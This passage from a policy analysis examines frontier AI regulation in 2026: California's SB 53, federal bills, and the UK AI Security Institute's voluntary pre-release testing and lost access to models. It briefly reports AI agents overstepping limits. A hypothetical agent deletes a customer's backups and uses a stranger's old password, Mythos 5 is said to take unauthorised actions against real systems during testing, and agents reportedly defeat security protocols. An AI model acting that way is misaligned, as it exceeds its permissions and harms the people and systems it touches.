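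They also point out that the companies hold most of the relevant information and that the industry has no settled norms about sharing it. The first laws should therefore generate evidence. Publication requirements, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations can provide it before anything goes wrong. Reports of harm add to it afterwards and may let agencies act under powers they already have.

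Suppose that five developers publish the level of hacking ability at which they restrict a model. A year later, a model that scored below its developer's limit is used in a serious attack. Officials now know that at least one limit was too high, and can see which of the others were similar. If the legislature then writes a limit into law, it has some reason to think the number is right, whereas it would have been guessing at the start.

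*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, develops this argument. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to give policymakers something useful to do in the meantime. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group behind the first report and helped write the second, now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates.

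The statute's own findings give good reason to expect low compliance costs, though they do not measure them. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Making this practice compulsory costs diligent companies little and prevents rivals from gaining an advantage by not publishing. It also stops companies from quietly giving up the practice. Companies can use the model cards they already publish as their transparency reports.

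*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, makes a similar case, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, credits the law's limited scope but objects that large developers have to file summaries on internal use even when nothing has changed. Important summaries could get lost among the routine ones unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns.

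That problem affects the whole argument about evidence, because documents have to be comparable and somebody has to study them. If A reports two weeks of testing by biologists and B reports a quiz, officials learn a good deal about the two companies and much less about which model is more dangerous. The working group had seen this coming. It wanted clear standards for what companies publish, and "robust mechanisms to independently verify safety claims". SB 53 implements the publication part of that advice much more fully than the verification part. (The group did not endorse any particular bill.)

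Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The committee report from the California Assembly (2025) described it as "a very light-touch approach" and recorded a Senate vote of 37 to 0. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, seems to regard it as worth having but less than California needed. Pho reports that he now thinks Newsom should have accepted the stricter SB 1047.

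### The objection that companies can promise very little

A's lawyers will advise it to replace the two-week test with "appropriate methods", because a vague promise is harder to break. A law intended to hold companies to their commitments could therefore lead them to make vaguer ones.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles of AI governance, such as safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement with those it examines.

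Supporters can reasonably reply that the leading companies had already published detailed frameworks before 2026. A company that wants to retreat to "appropriate methods" therefore has to publish the weaker version, with a justification that its rivals, staff and critics can read. It cannot omit the subject, because the framework must cover all ten. Most of these companies have also signed the EU's code, which requires them to write specific risk criteria. A company that has to prepare a detailed framework for the EU saves little effort by writing a vague one for California, although its lawyers may still prefer to keep the details confidential.

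The reply depends on embarrassment, which works on a company whose customers or employees would leave over a weak safety policy, but much less on one whose customers mainly want the most capable model at the lowest price. Embarrassment also has little effect on a company that never had a detailed framework, because it has no detailed commitments to weaken.

So the reply is more convincing if SB 53 is a first stage. If a company publishes an empty framework, legislators can see that and have a concrete reason to set a minimum. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law in roughly these terms, writing that it should not be "the final chapter" and that California still has to strengthen independent assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the legislature never acted on what it learned, companies like B could carry on as before.

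### The outside checks now being added

Since SB 53 passed, American policy has moved towards outside checks, first in other states. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with laws in New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, as California does, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. This makes reporting faster but doesn't add outside checks on the companies' work.

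Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor would notice that Company A had skipped its biology test even if no whistleblower came forward. The auditor could do something about Company B only if it can judge the framework itself, rather than just whether the company followed it.

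California has begun to set rules for AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire one. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

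*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that under SB 813, a voluntary audit is relevant in court if someone sues the developer over harm from its AI, but it does not settle the case. That gives companies some reason to hire an auditor, but a company that expects never to end up in court has less reason to do so and may be the one that most needs auditing.

Newsom then asked for more in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations his administration published two months later. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout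 training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. They would abandon the central choice in SB 53, which was to let each developer write its own standards. One can read this as an admission that the law was too weak. Its supporters can reply that the state watched what happened for a year and then asked for stronger powers, as they had said it should. Both readings seem right to me, but the second needs some evidence that SB 53's reports informed the change, but Newsom's order cites public revelations.

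The White House has its own safety accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on its first deadlines. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

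The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. SB 53 could give the promise to use an external auditor some legal force. If a large developer includes that promise in its published framework, California can sue it for not using one. A cautious company might therefore leave the auditor out.

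Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **SAFE** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company uses or releases them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the federal testing body, could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.
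- **MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before release and leave the testing to independent verification organisations.
- **FRONTIER**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three, SAFE would do the most about Company B, which would have to meet a standard it did not write. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties. However, it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, which is a long time in this field. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

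### Whether federal law displaces SB 53

A valid federal law can preempt, or override, SB 53. Congress has come closer to preempting it than the current bills suggest. In June 2026, a House draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to prevent differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

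Neither became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three December proposals would preempt stronger state laws. The proposals might still preempt state duties that are weaker than the federal ones, which would include much of SB 53 if SAFE passed.

The federal government could also challenge SB 53 in court. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. To block SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

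SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rule, but breaking that rule would also violate SB 53.

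## The case for the UK's voluntary testing by a government institute

The EU and California impose legal duties on developers and leave most of the testing to them. Britain has no such duties, but it employs more than a hundred technical specialists who test frontier models, often before release. This testing depends on developers choosing to take part. Its defenders think it works because it is voluntary, since companies are more open with a research partner than with an inspector. Two parliamentary committees now think Britain needs a law as well.

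### A research body without legal powers

AISI is part of the civil service. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes it as a directorate of that department. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT in July 2026. AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent at the end of November, but the AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office, which also announced AISI's new vice-chair in September.

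Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could change that. AISI relies on access agreements instead. DSIT (2026) said in its last annual report that AISI had reached them with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put its funding at £66 million a year. It also had priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million to give to outside researchers. By December its annual funding was £80 million, according to a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She compared this with global AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, about £25,000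 for every pound AISI receives. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though AISI will get only part of it.

### One model's path through a test

Suppose the imaginary company whose agent deleted a customer's backups had offered the agent's model to the AI Security Institute (AISI) six weeks before release. In 2024, during its first year, AISI described how it runs such a test. It called the scheme a work in progress, so some details have probably changed.

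Before a model arrives, AISI's staff write down each experiment they plan to run, including how they will score the answers and what sort of headline claims the final report will make. Research directors and outside advisers review the plan. AISI calls this "preregistration", and its main purpose is to save time by avoiding arguments about methods just before a launch. It should also make it harder for testers to pick the most striking comparison after seeing the results.

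The company then gives AISI a version of the model that will try to answer anything and the version that customers will get. With the second, testers can also find out how easily the safeguards fail. AISI also asks to switch other safeguards on and off, and to train the model further on particular tasks, as a determined attacker might.

The company's testers meet AISI's before and during the work to explain which techniques get the most out of the model, which safeguards the company plans to use, and what their own tests found. AISI wants the company to promise not to record what AISI's testers type. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test worthless. Inside AISI, the company and the test each get a code name, and only people on a named list can see the material.

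How far the testing goes depends on what the first results look like:

| Tier | When AISI uses it | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To spot possible concerns quickly | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | The light tests suggest a worrying advance on the best existing models | Tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks and bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
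| Elevated | The model's abilities have jumped, or the standard tests raise concerns | Full expert testing, and possibly studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Testing a model through all three tiers could easily take more than a month. A company that hands over its model two weeks before launch has in effect chosen the light tier, whatever that tier finds. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but someone then has to show that the two are similar enough.

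AISI compares the model's scores with those of other leading models and of people, either experts or novices depending on the danger being tested. Another AI model marks many of the answers using a guide written by specialists, and AISI checks these marks against those of human experts. Partial answers can earn partial credit, which matters because a model that completes eight of the ten steps in a cyberattack is a much more urgent concern than one that completes two, although both fail.

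AISI acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to have found the most that a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model. It also didn't know how often a dangerous model might pass the light tests and so never undergo the more thorough ones.

The imaginary company's model might have passed the tests this way. Logging in with a stranger's old password takes no new ability, so tests that look for a jump in ability could miss this habit. AISI's research has since expanded to cover how reliably AI systems behave as intended, so its testers would now have more reason to look for it.

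### Who sees the results, and what happens if they are bad

AISI reports its findings first to the developer. It aims to do so before the model is released, with enough detail for the company to fix problems but without revealing AISI's full methods. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touched on national security. AISI also briefs officials in Britain and allied governments about new capabilities and risks. It shares much less with the public. It published results for four large language models in its first year and has since produced a report on general trends, but it says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods.

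If the testers find a serious danger, the company can delay the release, or strengthen its safeguards and ask AISI to test them again. It can also release the model anyway, since no British law on frontier AI penalises that.

AISI can warn ministers, who can then put pressure on the company. Burnham phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in November 2026 to press them on the risks. Ministers can also prepare for the release, however the company responds. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into a type of software that hospitals use, a few weeks' warning gives the hospitals time to fix the software.

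AISI and the companies have not agreed on how bad a test result must be to stop a release. AISI wrote in 2024 that they needed a shared standard for how much capability was too dangerous and what a developer should then do. Without one, AISI and a company could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model, and the company would make the decision.

### Why companies might tell a research partner more

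AISI says working with companies gives it "privileged access" to how they develop their models and lets it support their safety decisions. The idea is that a company will tell a partner things it would not tell an inspector.

The European Commission can demand information that AISI has to request, but a legal demand produces only what officials know to ask for. The engineers who built a model know which odd prompts make it misbehave, and they will probably mention them more readily to a tester who wants to help fix the problem than to an official who could fine their employer for it.

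The companies also get free testing by specialists in return, some of whom can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and hacking that no private evaluator has. A developer that wants to avoid a disaster has good reason to accept the testing even if no law requires it.

All this is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders can't see what companies tell AISI or compare it with what they would tell a regulator. AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for access to future models, so it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them in public. Readers of its reports can't rule out that it has softened a finding, even if it never has. And the argument applies mainly to developers that are already willing to be tested. A company that has something to hide, or that considers safety testing a waste of time, can decline.

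### Scarce experts and quick changes

Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them could earn more at the companies that build the models, but AISI has recruited many of them. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who became vice-chair in September 2026, used to run OpenAI's governance team. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, described colleagues from around the world who had "answered the call".

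Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that AISI has been good at recruiting technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that testers elsewhere, including in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software.

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that researchers join AISI to do research, and that if it became a regulator, they would spend more time on procedure and some would leave. A research body can also change direction without waiting for a new law. During its first year, AISI widened its work on social harms to cover criminal misuse and threats to social stability. It now also studies whether people could keep control of an AI system that was working against them.

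This is a good argument for keeping AISI a research body, but it doesn't show that access to models should be voluntary. Parliament could require developers to submit their models for testing, give a separate regulator the power to enforce that, and let AISI's researchers continue their current work. The researchers would lose some goodwill if companies saw them as gathering information for the regulator, but a company could no longer end the testing by refusing to take part.

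### What leverage Britain has over foreign developers

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing on different grounds in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Business Quarter reports. He argued that companies in the United States and China do most frontier development, so a British law would do little to constrain it, and that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. He accepted that advanced models create security problems, but said Britain needs the same technology to deal with them.

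The best example for Reynolds is probably a model that finds security holes. Suppose Britain requires a test before release, and the American developer launches everywhere else first, leaving Britain until spring. Until then, attackers abroad could use the model against British hospitals, while the hospitals' own staff could not use it to find the holes first. The damage would spread well beyond technology companies, because British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services from abroad.

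However, Reynolds's argument is stronger against a law designed to slow AI down than against one that requires a test. A company that already gives AISI its models would lose little if the law required it to continue, unless the law also added delays or penalties. Most of the leading American developers have also signed the EU's code, so compulsory rules do not automatically drive them away. But the EU doesn't make developers wait for approval. If Britain did, it would be asking more of them than the EU does in return for access to a much smaller market.

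Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it took AISI 17 days to get its access back. They conclude that AISI can no longer take this access for granted and should also make itself useful in other ways, such as helping British testing firms grow and developing methods for verifying what AI agents do. They think AISI could also act as an honest broker between countries, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

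The day before Business Secretary Reynolds spoke, MI6 head Metreweli had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines, and to cover models that anyone can download. They may disagree less than it seems, since she could have had an international rule in mind and he objected to Britain acting alone. But her comparison with aircraft suggests compulsory testing, because aircraft makers cannot opt out of safety assessment.

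### Two committees call for legislation

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the more direct challenge to the voluntary system, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Most of the committee's MPs belong to Burnham's own Labour Party. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and wants the government to protect its talent and its cooperation with companies. But it points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

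The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or of the level at which a risk becomes too high
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, on containment, and on how companies use models internally before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
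6. no compulsory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download
9. inadequate rules on liability and on compensating victims
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

EU law already addresses several of these gaps, such as access to models and the power to restrict them, and California's law covers incident reports and some whistleblowers. The first gap is the hardest to fill. Both laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the committee thinks government should decide and answer to Parliament. The democratic argument is strong, but officials would still have to choose the thresholds while the science of testing is young.

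The committee thinks no single law would be enough, so it suggests combining targeted rules for known risks with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the biggest departure from California's approach. Under it, the imaginary company might be held responsible for the deleted backups even if it had followed every procedure, although a court would first have to decide what it could reasonably have done.

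The MPs accept much of Reynolds's premise. They note that most of the companies that build the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. They conclude that Britain needs both domestic rules and an international agreement, and have begun collecting evidence on a global convention for 2027.

Two months earlier, a committee of MPs and peers had called for legislation for other reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about harm that AI already does to individuals. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new AI regulator, bans on the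 most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations whose AI systems damage people's rights.

Testing a frontier model for its ability to help make weapons would prevent few of these harms. In that sense the report contains little criticism of AISI, and it credits the government with important steps on national security. The committee also found that large technology companies can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and are less able to spot or prevent problems. For example, an employer that buys software that wrongly flags its staff may be liable for a fault that only the developer could have found.

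In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, neither promised them nor ruled them out, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She gave the government's usual position that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", so a medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. This policy makes sense for risks that depend on the setting, but less sense for a dangerous ability that the developer built into the model before any hospital or employer bought it.

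### AISI's letter and the government's position

By September 2026 the government was more explicit about keeping its options open. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither promises nor rules out a law.

Two months later, pressure came from AISI's own directors, who wrote to the prime minister on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from their letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They don't know how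 far this will go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

Current techniques for keeping AI safe have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence shows that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a passage of the letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

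Supporters of the voluntary system can point to this episode as evidence that it works. AISI told the prime minister something alarming, and he repeated it to Parliament and had the letter published within a day. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Few research bodies get such a response, and AISI needed no legal powers to get it. But the letter weakens the case for relying on goodwill. If existing safety techniques may not work on the next generation of models, AISI will probably find more problems that a developer cannot fix before its planned release date. Companies have the most to lose by cooperating in those cases.

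Burnham set out four principles in response. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Byrne welcomed the principles, saying they echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had themselves said intervention was needed.

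For now, these principles are requests. The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He hopes to turn the principles into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

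An agreement among the G20 would largely resolve Reynolds's objection, because a developer could not avoid the tests by launching in another large market first. But it would need the support of the United States and China, where most of the developers are. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and Business Quarter reports that his government wants to remain able to introduce protections before the talks finish.

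## Whether a government can test a model that is being withheld

The European Commission can demand access to a model, the UK's AISI has to ask for it, and California does neither. In September 2026 AISI lacked access to at least one of the world's most capable models, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

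### How Washington came to look first

The US government also started with voluntary testing. In May 2026 its testing body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said it had updated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft made a parallel agreement with AISI. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the two bodies would evaluate frontier models, check their safeguards and develop better tests.

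In early June an executive order gave the US government a preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner". The preview is nominally voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the preview applies.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its two newest models. These were Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use because of its abilities in hacking and biology. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

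The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and considered the bypass minor. AISI and the US government had both helped to attack those safeguards before launch. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

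The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their end on 30 June. The company also promised the government more access before future releases, according to the trade publication GovConWire. In the meantime, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first such request before a launch. In August, officials met the companies to finalise a review process for "closed" models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

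By September, then, an American company deciding whether to show an unreleased model to foreigners had good reason to check with Washington first.

### The autumn of 2026

The September episode is murkier than the June one, because much of it rests on unnamed officials talking to newspapers.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for a set of US organisations, without prior testing by AISI | Anthropic announced the launch; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
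| Early September | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release | The Cabinet Office, on the record |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US has tested them | Unnamed sources; a British official confirms the report to Bloomberg the next day |
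| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request | The newspaper; Trump's representatives and the two companies do not immediately comment |

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* carries the Cabinet Office's statement, and Stan carries the director's acknowledgement. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the October report.

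Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper stories. The real interruption could have been longer or shorter. If it began with the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

Whether it did begin then depends on why Anthropic withheld that model, which the company didn't explain when journalists asked. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's order prompted the decision. But Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico reported any request, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in between. There may have been an earlier private request. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy would also allow AISI to test a model once the Americans had finished.

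Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that the earlier Mythos 5 had also been restricted to American organisations, yet AISI was allowed to test it. She also reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 recently took unauthorised actions against real systems during one of AISI's tests. This might explain the change without any pressure from Washington, but Ticong doesn't say that the pause covered Mythos 5.1.

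The British government's secrecy makes this harder to settle. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which companies had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary", for commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Cabinet Office did mention GPT-6 Astra in September, when it had good news. If the government announces only its successes, outsiders will find it difficult to count the failures.

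### Goodwill and diplomacy

Critics of the voluntary system can say that it failed the first time a more powerful government put pressure on it. AISI lost its access without anyone having to break a law or even a public promise. Supporters of the system can say that Narayan privately lobbied the White House, as Butcher relays from the Telegraph, and got the access back within weeks. Parliament could not have passed a law in that time, and a court case would probably have taken even longer.

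But diplomacy did not help with the models that were already out. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with the three models launched on 22 September, two days before the news broke. AISI could still test them once they were public, and might find serious problems. But as Ticong points out, it had by then missed the period when a developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. Anthropic's two September launches were three weeks apart, so even a short interruption can make AISI miss the chance to test a model before its release.

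AISI's own director acknowledged the loss of access to Mythos 5.1, but the evidence that access was restored is mainly a single newspaper's report. I would therefore give more weight to the loss than to the restoration, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who know the British system well, accept that access did return.

The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Britain makes much the same argument for its own early access but, unlike the United States, has no legal power over the companies' exports.

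### Whether a British law would have helped

Suppose that Parliament had already required developers to give AISI any frontier model before releasing it in Britain.

Such a law might well have helped in September. The White House had only made a request, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have answered that British law left them no choice. The White House would then have had to drop the matter or issue an order. RUSI warns that the US government can compel what companies now offer voluntarily, and the June controls showed that it can. Still, a formal order is more conspicuous than an informal request, and a company can challenge it in court.

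Whether a law covered a withheld model would depend heavily on its wording. Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a law about products released in Britain would not have covered it. Fable 5.1 was generally available and is the same model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's announcement as quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A law that covered the underlying model would therefore have applied to both.

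The same law would have been useless in June. Most of AISI's staff presumably count as foreign nationals under the American export order, so Anthropic could not have given them access without violating it. Britain could have fined Anthropic for obeying the order or banned the model, which was already switched off, but neither would have given AISI access. An exemption for AISI in the order would have helped far more, and Britain could have obtained one only through diplomacy.

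A statute would protect AISI from a developer's reluctance and from informal pressure, but not from a determined American government. It would still be useful because developers will sometimes have their own reasons to refuse a test, such as a tight launch schedule or a worrying result last time, and ministers can't resolve those by lobbying the White House.

### What the EU could have demanded

The EU already has the kind of power that Britain lacks. RUSI points out that the legal basis for the EU's power is published, whereas the threshold behind the American preview is classified.

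Fable 5.1 would probably have given the AI Office authority to test Mythos 5.1, because the Act regulates the model and both products use the same one. But that authority is for investigating compliance and risk. It doesn't guarantee the Commission a few weeks with every new model before launch, which AISI had and lost. An EU official would also count as a foreign national under an order like June's. The Commission could respond by restricting the model in a much larger market than Britain's, but that would not get the model tested.

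The AI Office has formally requested information, but it is unclear whether the office has also evaluated a model itself or received any of the Mythos models early.

Some organisations outside the United States did get an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page that also lists earlier announcements, mentions an expansion of access to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. RUSI saw this as partly an attempt to make amends with Europeans. These organisations wanted to find security flaws in their own software, so their access is little evidence of whether a regulator could test the model. The June order came ten days after the expansion.

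### Whether binding rules cost access

Ministers who defend the voluntary system worry that a law would drive developers away. Companies have held products back from Europe. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would withhold its upcoming Llama models that handle both images and text from the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Meta's main dispute at the time was over training AI on Europeans' posts.

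These three cases show that the threat is real, but they are weak evidence about compulsory safety testing. They happened before the EU's duties on frontier developers applied, and the disputes were over privacy and competition law. A privacy rule may force a developer to train its model differently, whereas a developer can usually comply with a testing rule by handing over a model it has already built.

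The events of 2026 also fit the theory badly. Washington caused the June shutdown, which affected the EU and Britain in the same way even though only the EU has a binding law. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 to users globally a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and made Fable 5.1 generally available a month after the office gained them. This is only one company over one summer, but its behavior does not suggest that European law was its biggest problem.

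A stronger worry is that companies would still sell their models in a country with binding rules but tell its officials less. Writing for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel says labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. She gives no examples, but she has run workshops on access with people from the frontier labs, so she may well have heard this from them. Her claim supports the British argument that a research partner learns things an inspector doesn't.

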